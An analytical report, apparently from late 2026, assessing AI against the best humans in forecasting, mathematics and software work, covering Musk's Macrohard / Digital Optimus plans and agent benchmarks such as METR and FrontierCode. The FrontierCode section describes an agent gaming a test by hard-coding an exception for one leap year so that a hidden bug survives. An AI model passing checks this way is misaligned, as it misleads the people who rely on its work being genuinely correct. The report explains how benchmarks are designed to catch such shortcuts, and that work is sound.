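Forecasting tests a different kind of judgement, because the answers don't exist when people and machines make their predictions. A typical question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in the next quarter. Forecasters have to find and weigh relevant information and give probabilities, and they lose points for being too confident as well as for being wrong.

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to both people and AI systems. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August 2026 an AI system called laertes led the summer contest with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and no AI had won the Cup before.

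Metaculus, the website that runs the Cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) shows that the professionals' lead almost vanished between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

| Period | Professionals' lead (points per question) | Too large to put down to chance? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
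| October to December 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The summer result was a tie, but Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either side could have been somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. If the ten professionals and the ten best bots were equally good and their scores were independent, the professionals would take the top four places about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that the very best people were still ahead. It would be weaker if many bots used the same underlying model, because they would then tend to fail together.

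ForecastBench, a separate test, gave a similar result in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. But some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's current estimate. None of 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten that estimate, so a system that copied it would also have scored well.

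By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considered AI at least as good as the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He was less sure about conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. He also wrote that the leading systems were mostly specialised products from start-ups, with general models such as ChatGPT about six months behind. This is a problem if Musk's claim is about one system smarter than any human, because OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the start-ups' forecasters set these records separately.

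### Work in which people still lead

When Marcus offered Musk a bet in 2024, he pointed out that a sceptic can refute the claim that AI beats the best humans at everything by finding just one piece of intellectual work that the best people can do and AI can't.

The smartest humans were probably still ahead of AI in physics research. Calculation comes late in a project, after somebody has chosen a question worth asking and made it solvable. When a question proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is just as interesting. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are poor at changing direction, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues stress that they could not quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences. By October, AI had not yet produced a notable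 breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite its near-perfect score on the calculations. *PHYRD* (2026), which tests agents on reproducing and extending published physics, also found that the remaining failures involve theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra.

Experts are probably still better at explaining mathematics, too. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help, and complained that its citations were often irrelevant. Alpöge released no readable paper for the Riemann hypothesis because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas.

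Aaronson's post also contains some evidence on factual reliability. By 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, but people had retracted several without one. So people were still announcing false AI proofs that no program had checked. Human mathematicians publish mistakes too, so this doesn't show that AI was less reliable than the best of them. But it suggests that AI's record in mathematics would be harder to match in law, history or journalism, where no such program exists.

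In September, Marcus listed errors that machines still make and most people don't, starting with making things up. He also said that only the smartest people can write novels and articles worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. He offered no measurements for either, and prize-worthy writing is hard to measure because prize juries disagree even about books by people.

These examples make it very unlikely that AI beat the best humans at everything, but they don't show whether it beat them at most things. Researchers prefer tasks with answers they can check, so mathematics, calculation and programming dominate the tests, and AI does very well in all three. To settle the question, somebody would have to compare AI with the best person at each task in a representative sample of the work people do at computers.

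### Marcus's ten challenges

In December 2024 Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten tasks that cover more of ordinary life than these tests do. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two require an expert, and four are at the limit of what people can do.

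| Challenge | What success requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Explain the characters and plot twist, know when to laugh, invent nothing | Undecided |
| Understand a new novel | Reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Undecided |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | New York Times quality, with no invented facts | Undecided |
| Learn almost any new video game | Master the basics within hours and solve original puzzles | Undecided |
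| Write legal briefs | Persuasive argument, with no invented cases | Undecided |
| Write a large program | More than 10,000 lines without bugs, from a plain description | Undecided |
| Write books | Pulitzer standard, with little or no human help | Undecided |
| Write screenplays | Oscar standard, with little or no human help | Undecided |
| Make scientific discoveries | Nobel standard and paradigm-shifting, with little or no human help | Strong case, if mathematics counts |
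| Turn written proofs into checkable form | 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas | Very probably feasible |

AI could still pass the eight undecided tasks. The proofs, physics calculations and forecasts don't bear on them, and a panel of judges will decide them only after 2027. The judges are to ask whether a task was technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so a system could pass without anyone having demonstrated it in public.

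The last challenge looks the safest. If AI can write millions of lines of checkable proof for a new theorem, it can very probably translate ordinary published proofs into the same form. The two jobs differ a little, because a system writing its own proof can choose steps that are easy to formalise, while a translator has to handle any gaps the human author left.

For scientific discovery, the Unique Games proof is a better candidate than the Riemann proof because it probably needed less human help. A proof of the conjecture surely meets the standard of importance, since Subhash Khot won the Nevanlinna Prize, then one of the highest honours in theoretical computer science, largely for proposing it. The judges would still have to decide whether mathematics is science and whether the proof changed how researchers think. OpenAI had not yet announced either this proof or its Navier–Stokes result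 when Marcus last reviewed the ten challenges in early September 2026.

Even if AI passes both of these challenges, it still needs to pass six of the other eight. It has a strong claim to having passed one of the hardest, while some that an ordinary adult could manage remain undecided, so success at the hard tasks doesn't show that AI can do the easy ones.

### xAI's own models

Another company's AI could make Musk's broader predictions come true, but his reported forecast that xAI could reach AGI, perhaps in 2026, depends on xAI's own models.

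None of the record results in mathematics came from an xAI model. Chandra and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese companies, but not xAI, so their results don't show how Grok would have done. xAI did better on ForecastBench, where the gap between each of its two entries and the superforecasters was small enough to be due to chance. That is evidence of strength in one field, which is far short of AGI, and Musk ranked Grok behind two rivals in September. xAI may have a stronger model that it hasn't released, but it has published nothing comparable to the autumn's proofs.

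### All humans combined

There is no agreed way to measure humanity's combined intelligence, so the claim that AI will exceed it has no clear test. People can estimate computing power, but the "sentient compute" of Musk's 2024 interview, which Marcus transcribed, doesn't measure intelligence.

A measure based on how much a system processes could easily score the weaker system higher. In the TheoPhysEval results with web search, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash processed about 1,026 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) and solved 27 problems, while GPT-6 Astra processed about 37 million and solved 49. The comparison is rough because models do different amounts of computing per token.

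Better methods can also reduce the computing a task needs. The schoolbook way of multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns takes about a trillion multiplications. At the growth rate that OpenAI proved possible in October, the figure would be nearer a billion. This estimate ignores a constant factor that might make the method useless in practice. A thousandfold saving would let the same chips do far more.

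Adding more systems to a team can make its forecasts worse. Wilson found that in summer 2026 a team of the ten best bots trailed the professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

Any comparison of AI's computing power with humanity's also depends on how much computing a brain does, and estimates of that differ by factors of thousands. If AI hardware grows tenfold a year, as Musk argued in 2024, two reasonable estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000 would put the date at which AI overtakes humanity four years apart, which is almost as long as the five years Musk's own forecast looked ahead.

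Comparing what AI and humanity achieve avoids the exchange rate but makes it necessary to decide who gets credit. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. If AI's total includes everything it learned from people, it passes humanity almost as soon as it adds something of its own. If the total excludes people's contributions, somebody has to decide how much of the Riemann proof to credit to Claude, to Alpöge and to the mathematicians whose work they used.

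## Macrohard, the plan for a software company run by AI

Macrohard is a more concrete test of Musk's expectations than any comparison between AI and humanity's combined intelligence, because outsiders can eventually see whether a software company can run without human workers. As of 5 December 2026, more than fifteen months after Musk announced the project, no such company existed. Tesla had joined xAI in the work, but neither had released a product called Macrohard or Digital Optimus, Musk's other name for it.

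| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Musk hints at a software company made of AI agents | His posts on X |
| 1 August 2025 | xAI applies for the trademark "Macrohard" | US trademark records |
| 22 August 2025 | Musk announces the project | His post on X |
| January 2026 | Tesla reveals a $2 billion investment in xAI | Tesla's own announcement |
| February 2026 | Macrohard becomes one of xAI's four development teams | xAI's reorganisation |
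| March 2026 | The team's leader leaves and work reportedly pauses | Press reports, with unnamed sources for the pause |
| 11 March 2026 | Musk presents Macrohard as a joint project with Tesla, also called Digital Optimus | His post on X |
| July 2026 | Musk calls progress on Digital Optimus "promising" | Transcript of a Tesla earnings call |
| August 2026 | SpaceX completes its purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools | Company statements |
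| About September 2026 | A reported launch date passes without a release | A second-hand report of Musk's forecast |

### The announcement

Musk hinted in July 2025 that xAI was building a software company out of AI agents, and on 1 August xAI applied to trademark the name Macrohard. Quartz's *Elon Musk said he’s launching yet another company* reports that the application covered "agentic artificial intelligence" and software that produces speech and text. Companies can apply for a trademark before they have anything to sell, so the filing showed only that xAI was interested in the name.

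Musk announced the project publicly three weeks later and invited people to join xAI and help build it. "It's a tongue-in-cheek name, but the project is very real!" he wrote. The name plays on Microsoft, since "macro" and "hard" are the opposites of "micro" and "soft". He didn't say when the company would be running.

A user of X asked Grok what Macrohard would sell. Grok replied that Macrohard would offer specialised agents for coding, image generation and office routines, and that AI would build and run the whole company. The reply is weak evidence of xAI's plans, because a language model can piece together a plausible answer from a few public posts.

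Grok's reply also did not distinguish between a company that sells AI agents and a company run by AI. OpenAI sells agents and still employs thousands of people, whereas a company run by AI would have no human employees doing its work, whatever it sold. If xAI launched a good agent called Macrohard, it would not yet have the "purely AI" company that Musk described.

### Musk's argument

Musk's reasoning in the announcement was that companies like Microsoft do not themselves make physical hardware, so "it should be possible to simulate them entirely with AI". He left out some steps. The full argument seems to be:

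1. Software companies make no physical products.
2. So everything they take in and everything they put out is information.
3. In principle, AI can process any information that people can.
4. So in principle, AI can do everything a software company does.

The statement about hardware is roughly true. Microsoft sells game consoles and laptops but relies heavily on other manufacturers to make them. It also runs enormous data centres, which need electricians and guards. The data centres don't weaken the argument much, because an AI-run company could rent computers, as most small software companies already do.

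If the argument is right, it also applies to banks, insurers, law firms and newspapers, which deal mainly in information too. Musk would probably accept this, since he expects AI to do everything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. But it means that software companies are not especially easy for AI to run. The argument assumes that AI can process any information that people can, which is close to the practical definition of AGI and is hard to achieve.

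The words "in principle" also leave the claim without a date. Someone in 1950 could have argued that a computer would one day beat the world chess champion, because a game of chess consists entirely of information. They would have been right, but it didn't happen until 1997, 47 years later.

The weakest step in the argument is from a company having "no physical products" to its being "nothing but information". A company also has legal duties, a reputation and relationships with its customers. AI can write a contract, but the contract matters only because a court will enforce it against somebody. Companies have four things besides information, any one of which could stop AI from replacing them.

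Experienced employees know things that nobody has recorded, such as why an ugly piece of old code must stay, or which customer calls requests urgent when they aren't. An AI system that read all of a company's documents would miss this knowledge. The best reply is that Macrohard would start from nothing, so there would be no old employees whose memories it needed. Its agents would communicate in text, so they could keep a complete record of every decision.

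That reply deals with the company's own knowledge but not its customers'. Suppose a hospital orders a program to schedule its nurses. The written rules say that any qualified nurse can cover any shift, but the ward manager knows that two of the nurses must never work together. The program will fail unless someone finds this out. Unwritten knowledge like this makes the job slower but not impossible, because an agent could interview the manager, show her a draft schedule and ask what is wrong with it, as a good human analyst would.

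Businesses hesitate to trust a supplier with no history with their payroll or medical records, and they like to have a person to call when something breaks. New companies run by people overcome the same reluctance with free trials, low prices and guarantees. An AI-run company could do the same, and could answer the phone at any hour. But agents running on one model tend to fail together, so a good record over two years would reassure customers less than the same record from a varied human staff.

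Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be human. AI is also hard to hold legally responsible, because courts can't imprison software and a company with no assets of its own has little to lose from a fine. But Musk's plan does not need AI to have legal rights, because a handful of people could own the company, sit on its board and sign its accounts while AI did all the daily work.

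This arrangement satisfies the law, but the directors would be answerable for work they hadn't seen. Sensible directors would want somebody to check it, especially where a mistake could do more harm. One cautious owner might be enough for an AI-run company that makes puzzle games, but a company selling aircraft software would probably end up with a department of human inspectors, even if the AI wrote better code than they could.

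Copying what Microsoft's employees do would not reproduce Microsoft's position in the market. Its customers have years of files in its formats, staff who know its programs, and multi-year contracts, so even an equally good rival would have to persuade them to switch. But Macrohard could advertise on the social network Musk controls, and Tesla and SpaceX could be its first large customers. AI might also make switching much cheaper by converting the files and retraining the staff.

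But Microsoft could also use AI to cut its costs, and so could thousands of new companies. If AI makes good software cheap to produce, software prices will tend to fall, and users will get most of the benefit. Objections about sales and distribution therefore count more against Macrohard as a business than against its technical feasibility.

None of these objections refutes Musk's claim that AI could in principle run a software company. Together they suggest that AI could take over nearly all the work of a small, low-risk software company well before it could replace a company like Microsoft. They also suggest that a "purely AI" company would probably still need a few human owners to monitor it.

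### The first design: a company of Grok agents

In the 2025 version, xAI would run many copies of Grok and give them different jobs. Some would write code, some would test it, and others would imitate customers, using the program to see whether it made sense. The coders would fix the problems the others found, and the cycle would repeat until the program was good enough.

The imitation customers are the cleverest part of the plan. Ordinary automatic tests check whether a program does what its author intended, but they don't reveal that a new user can't find the "save" button. Companies pay people to discover such problems, and an agent that could do it hundreds of times overnight would save weeks.

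Using Grok as both the coder and the imitation customer also carries an obvious risk. The customer may find a button easily because Grok would have put it in the same place. Some faults, such as crashes, don't depend on taste. But where quality depends on human judgement, the agents could agree that a program was excellent while real customers disliked it, so the company would eventually need complaints from real customers.

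### The second design: Digital Optimus

On 11 March 2026, Musk changed the emphasis by presenting Macrohard as a joint project of xAI and Tesla, also called Digital Optimus after Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. In the excerpt of his post in Circlo (2026), Grok is the "master conductor/navigator" and directs a second AI system, which processes and acts on the past five seconds of computer screen activity. According to Catenaa's *Musk Unveils Joint Project Between Tesla And xAI* (2026), Tesla develops this second system, which works from live video of the screen and from keyboard and mouse actions.

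Musk compared Tesla's agent to System 1 and Grok to System 2, two kinds of human thought that some psychologists distinguish. System 1 is fast and instinctive, like catching a ball, and System 2 is slow and deliberate, like doing long division. The agent would run on AI4, the computer in Tesla's current cars, while Grok would run on xAI's servers, which use Nvidia chips.

The split is mostly meant to cut costs. Suppose an office task takes 300 clicks and keystrokes. A large model that chooses every one has to run 300 times. If it only writes a ten-step plan, and a small, cheap model carries out each step, the large model runs perhaps ten times. But it has to run again each time the small model gets stuck, so the saving disappears if that happens often.

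On Tesla's earnings call in July, Musk was confident that Tesla could adapt its driving software to build the fast agent, Digital Optimus. Statementdog's transcript of the call, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), quotes him describing it as "driving a computer screen in the same way you drive a car". Tesla's driving software turns camera images into steering and braking, and Digital Optimus would turn images of a screen into mouse movements and keystrokes.

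The comparison holds in some ways. Both jobs turn video into a small set of control inputs, and a system can learn both by imitating recordings of people. But Tesla has millions of cars that can record driving, and it has no comparable source of screen recordings from office workers. Office work also varies more than driving. Roads in different cities follow broadly similar rules, but two companies may use completely different accounting programs, and an employee may have to learn a new one at short notice.

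Mistakes also have different consequences in driving and computer work. A driver may have half a second to correct an error, and a crash can kill. Most mistakes at a computer are harmless because the user can undo them, but a few are permanent, such as emailing a salary list to the whole company. Avoiding those depends less on good reflexes than on recognizing when to stop and think, which Musk's design leaves mainly to Grok.

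### Video or screenshots

Musk stressed in July that Digital Optimus would use real-time video at a high frame rate, unlike systems that work from screenshots. A typical screenshot agent sends an image of the screen to a large model, which picks one action, such as clicking on a menu. After the computer carries out the action, the agent takes another screenshot and repeats the process.

Five seconds of video at 30 frames a second would contain 150 images. A screenshot agent that took three seconds per action would capture at most two in that time. It could miss a warning that appeared and vanished between screenshots, and it would be very poor at tasks that need steady control, such as dragging a shape into place in a drawing or playing a fast game. An agent that watches video could also detect that a progress bar was still moving and wait, while a screenshot agent might treat the program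 as frozen.

For most office work, this advantage is small. A spreadsheet doesn't change while nobody is typing, so 150 pictures of it contain hardly more information than one, yet the agent has to process them all unless it can skip the duplicates. Understanding the spreadsheet usually matters more, and a large model that spends three seconds processing one picture may do that better than a small one that processes 150 in the same time.

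Agents can also write code without looking at a screen, by reading and editing files directly and running commands. This is faster and avoids misreading what's on a screen. Digital Optimus would therefore be least useful for writing code, the central job of a software company. It could still help by testing programs as a customer would and by operating the many accounting, sales and design programs that work best through a screen.

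### One task, step by step

Suppose a manager types, "Pay this month's invoice from our laptop supplier if it matches the order." In the design Musk described, Grok would break the request into steps: find the invoice, find the order, compare them, enter the payment and report back.

Grok sends the Tesla agent the first step, which is to open the supplier's latest email and save the attachment. The agent locates the mail program on the desktop, moves the mouse to it and clicks. Once the window opens, the agent finds the message and saves the file. These actions need so little thought that a person could do them while talking to someone else.

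The agent then opens the invoice, which is for $10,800, covering 12 laptops at $900 each. It switches to the purchasing program and spends twenty seconds searching for the order, by which time the invoice is no longer in its five-second window. Unless Grok noted the figures or the agent kept its own notes, the agent has to go back and look again. A short memory reduces the computing the fast agent needs but leaves Grok with much of the work of keeping track of information.

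The order turns out to be for 10 laptops, totaling $9,000. The agent could type in the payment, but the instruction was to pay only if the two matched, so Grok has to decide what to do about the difference. The supplier may have made a mistake, or a colleague may have ordered two more by phone. A good planner would do what a sensible employee would, and tell the agent to write to the manager instead of paying.

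If the agent misreads the order as 12 laptops and reports a match, the company overpays by $1,800 even though Grok's plan and reasoning were sound. To prevent this, Grok would have to inspect the screen itself before any step that spends money. Musk's July description, in which the large model provides tasks and Digital Optimus "goes and does those tasks", doesn't include such a check. This is an ordinary engineering problem, which banks solve with human staff by requiring a second signature. But each check uses the expensive model again, which makes the system cost more to run.

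### Boxes, cars and charging stations

Tesla plans to put an AI4 computer in a box with an x86 computer, the kind of machine that runs most office software. The AI4 would watch and operate the x86 machine as an employee would. Tesla would then pack many of these pairs into a container, which Musk calls a megapod, and could place it anywhere with electricity.

*Elon Musk Says 'Digital Optimus' Works On All Tesla Cars* (Jain, 2026) reports that Musk also said Digital Optimus will work on every Tesla with AI4 hardware, and that the company would deploy millions of dedicated units at Superchargers, Tesla's charging stations. In July he said those stations had about seven gigawatts of power available. Divided among five million units, that would be 1,400 watts each, several times what an office computer uses. So electricity wouldn't rule out the plan, although charging cars would also use some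 of it.

Running office work on parked cars is harder to imagine. A law firm would be reluctant to have its clients' contracts processed in a stranger's garage, and the owner might drive the car away before the work is finished. The containers avoid these problems, and Musk described them in the most detail on the July call.

He also gave a reason for building the agent that has nothing to do with software companies. Tesla needs the technology for Optimus anyway, because the physical robot has to be able to use touchscreens and computers. This second purpose makes Digital Optimus more likely to survive. But it also shows how far the project had moved from its goal in August 2025, which was a company with no human staff. In his opening remarks in July 2026, Musk spoke of a system that operates a computer and didn't mention running a company.

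### The stall in March 2026

In February 2026, xAI reorganised into four development teams, one of which was Macrohard. Toby Pohlen, one of xAI's founding researchers, took charge of it and left the company within weeks. In mid-March, Quiroz-Gutierrez cited a report that the project was on "pause", and attributed the stall to the loss of staff. About a dozen senior engineers had left before the latest founders did.

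Pohlen's exit is well established. The pause is less certain because it comes from unnamed sources cited by Business Insider, and xAI did not immediately respond when Fortune asked for comment. People who leave a company or lose an internal argument sometimes describe its projects too harshly. But the report fits what was visible from outside, since the project had lost its leader and the company had lost most of its founders.

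Wallstreetcn's *Big Tech" challenges Microsoft* (2026) noted other reports from the same week that Tesla was taking over a stalled agent project from xAI. This would explain how the pause fits with Musk's announcement of Digital Optimus on 11 March. xAI's own version may have stopped, while a version that relied on Tesla's engineers took over the name.

Tesla and xAI had probably agreed to work together on Digital Optimus at least several weeks before the stall became public. That makes it less likely that Musk invented the joint project to cover up a failure, though the timing of his post may well have been a response to the bad news. Tesla had revealed its $2 billion investment in xAI on 28 January, as Fortune (2026) reported, and Musk described Digital Optimus as part of that investment agreement. One of Tesla's lawyers said on the July call that an investment and framework agreement signed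 earlier in the year covered the project, according to Dolphin Research's *TSLA (2Q26 Trans)* (2026).

Musk said that week that he was rebuilding xAI, which also suggests that something had gone wrong, although he meant the whole company and didn't single out Macrohard. He said he and a colleague were going back through old job applications to find good people xAI had rejected, and he apologised to them.

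People still have to build the first version of a software company run by AI, so a shortage of engineers can delay it. But if xAI's agents had already been able to do much of a software company's work in March, the loss of a dozen senior engineers should have hurt less than it did. xAI was the obvious place to try the agents first. The stall is some evidence that the agents were not yet very useful there, though a team can also lose direction for reasons unrelated to its technology.

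### Cursor and the lag in coding

Musk has admitted that Grok trailed its rivals in coding. This weakness matters more for Macrohard than for most AI companies, because coding would be its main work rather than one product among several. By mid-March, xAI had hired two people from Cursor, which was ahead of it in coding and makes software that lets programmers hand part of their work to AI agents.

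On 21 April xAI announced a much larger deal, which gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or else pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. Buying Cursor would therefore cost SpaceX $50 billion more than declining to. On 16 June, four days after its shares began trading, SpaceX chose to buy. It paid in shares and completed the purchase on 14 August. Cursor's Michael Truell became xAI's chief product officer.

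The $60 billion price was about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor the previous November. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a forecast that the market for coding tools would grow from $7.65 billion in 2025 to $22.2 billion in 2030. Even at a generous ten times annual sales, Cursor would have to sell $6 billion a year to be worth $60 billion, which is more than a quarter of the market forecast for 2030. SpaceX must have expected the market to grow faster, or thought that Cursor would be worth more as part of SpaceX than on its own.

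Caswell (2026), in *SpaceX just spent $60 billion on Cursor*, took the purchase as a sign that the AI industry was moving from chatbots that answer questions to agents that complete work. That is a fair reading of the industry, but the purchase fits less well with the plan for Macrohard. Someone who expected AI to make it possible to copy any software company soon and cheaply would have little reason to spend $60 billion on one that people had built.

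The best defence of the deal is that SpaceX was buying what AI could not copy. Cursor had paying customers, a good reputation among programmers and extensive experience of how they use agents. xAI could use all of this to train better coding models, which would bring Macrohard closer. This defence is reasonable, but it concedes part of the case against Musk's original argument, because if customers and reputation are worth tens of billions of dollars, a software company is more than the information its staff process.

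Although xAI owned Cursor, it still depended on competitors. In August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, saying that Musk's companies had violated contracts. It lifted the restriction on 2 December. As long as programmers want to use OpenAI's models in Cursor, OpenAI can make one of xAI's main products less attractive by withholding them.

### What xAI and Tesla had released by December 2026

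xAI's products in December were Cursor, the Grok models and tools built on them, the online encyclopedia Grokipedia and the social network X. Cursor and Grok Build, xAI's own coding tool, help people make software. In both, a person still chooses what to build and decides whether the result is good enough. Neither is designed to find customers, set prices, answer complaints or keep accounts without human staff.

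xAI or Tesla may have a private version of Digital Optimus that works better than anything the public has seen. Musk's comment in July that it was "looking promising" suggests that a version of some kind existed. It also suggests that the version was not finished, because he is not usually shy about announcing a success. And SpaceX had not dropped the older name, which appeared in its share filing a few months after the reported pause.

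Only one launch date for the project seems to be in circulation, and the evidence for it is poor. Basenor's *Tesla & xAI's Digital Optimus* (2026), a blog post that cites a Tesla news account on X, reported in March that the launch was about six months away. TeslaMagz wrote after the same announcement that there was no specific timeline or demonstration. Both could be accurate if Musk gave the estimate in a separate reply that TeslaMagz hadn't seen.

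If Musk did say six months, he was predicting a launch in about September 2026. Almost nine months had passed by 5 December, so the delay factor was already close to 1.5 and still rising. That is a modest delay for an ambitious software project, and much smaller than Grok 5's. It would also affect the computer-operating agent, only one of the parts an AI-run company would need.

In October 2025 Musk announced that xAI had set up a studio to make video games with AI and planned to release a great AI-generated game before the end of 2026. This would be a smaller test of the original idea, since a game is a complete piece of software and players would soon decide whether it was any good. With less than four weeks left, xAI had not released the game.

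## Tests of AI agents doing a software company's work

Macrohard had released nothing by December 2026, so the best evidence about whether its plan could work comes from other people's experiments and from companies that already use AI heavily. A software company writes code, then reviews and maintains it for years. It also chooses which products to make, sells them, supports customers, and handles its finances and legal work. Researchers have mostly tested these jobs separately.

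Existing tests cover coding better than the rest of a software company's work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the programming tasks that agents can complete. FrontierCode, a test by the coding company Cognition, covers repairs to existing programs. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, including design, video, architecture and some web apps. TheAgentCompany is a simulated office with tasks in engineering, project management, personnel, finance and administration. The main evidence on selling and customer support comes from Vending-Bench and Anthropic's Project Vend, in which AI ran small shops that sold mostly snacks.

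By December 2026, AI was much closer to doing the programming than the rest of the work.

| Part of the work | Main evidence | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | METR, FrontierCode, company records | AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies |
| Reviewing and maintaining code | FrontierCode, company records | Best score about half marks, and people still steer most changes |
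| Choosing products | METR's tests of judgement | Below the standard that METR's staff would use |
| Selling | Vending-Bench, Project Vend | Profitable on a small scale, but far from the best possible |
| Supporting customers | Project Vend | Workable, but customers could talk the agent into bad deals |
| Money and law | TheAgentCompany, Vending-Bench, Project Vend | Serious errors in tests from 2025 and early 2026 |

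### How long a programming task AI can finish

METR grades the difficulty of each task by how long it takes the skilled programmers who complete it. Agents attempt the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results, which shows how its chance of success falls as the human time increases. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%.

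When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the best horizon would be about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, by the end of 2027, Musk's deadline for AI to do everything digital at a superhuman level.

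A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could therefore rely on such an agent for some jobs, but repeated attempts wouldn't help with others.

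The human times also come from people who are new to the task, much like a contractor on the first day. An employee who had worked on the same program for years would need less time. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, while most jobs involve other people and have goals that can't be scored automatically. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

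The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Such an error is a real possibility because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

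There is also some reason to doubt that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore required little improvement in AI ability, and a trend line that includes it could be too optimistic.

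### Work that no program can mark

METR has begun to test judgement as well. In one task, agents designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs. This resembles choosing a product, because METR makes tests of AI and an agent has to work out which new test would be worth having. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

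The agents were improving, though. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it's hard to predict how fast AI will get better at them.

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six AI models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so leading on standard tests did not guarantee employee-level work. A research group's work differs from a software company's, but both include many tasks whose quality only an experienced colleague can judge.

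### Changes that a maintainer would accept

Much of the work at an established software company is changing existing programs, and a change can pass every automated test and still be bad. For example, if a calendar program shows the wrong day in leap years and the test checks only 2028, an agent could pass by adding an exception for 2028. The program would still show the wrong day in 2032.

Cognition designed FrontierCode to catch this kind of shortcut. Each task gives an agent a real open-source program and one problem to fix. In the version that Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes, the change has to pass tests that the agent can't see and meet requirements written by the program's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The requirements cover whether the fix works, whether it leaves everything else intact, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions. The maintainers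 spent about 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that FrontierCode passes bad changes 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, an older coding test.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Human programmers can keep such an agent's good changes and repair or reject the rest, so a company that employs them can benefit a great deal from it. A company without programmers needs some other way to tell which changes are good. FrontierCode also starts from a problem that somebody has already noticed and described, whereas maintainers have to find problems themselves and decide which of several hundred complaints to deal with first.

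### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, selected from a larger set collected from Upwork freelancers. Each project comes with a client's brief and a professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

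The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the researchers released the test in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. An earlier figure of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the US government restricted access to the model before the researchers had finished. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may well do better. Grok 4, an xAI model from July 2025, scored 2.1% in the same comparison.

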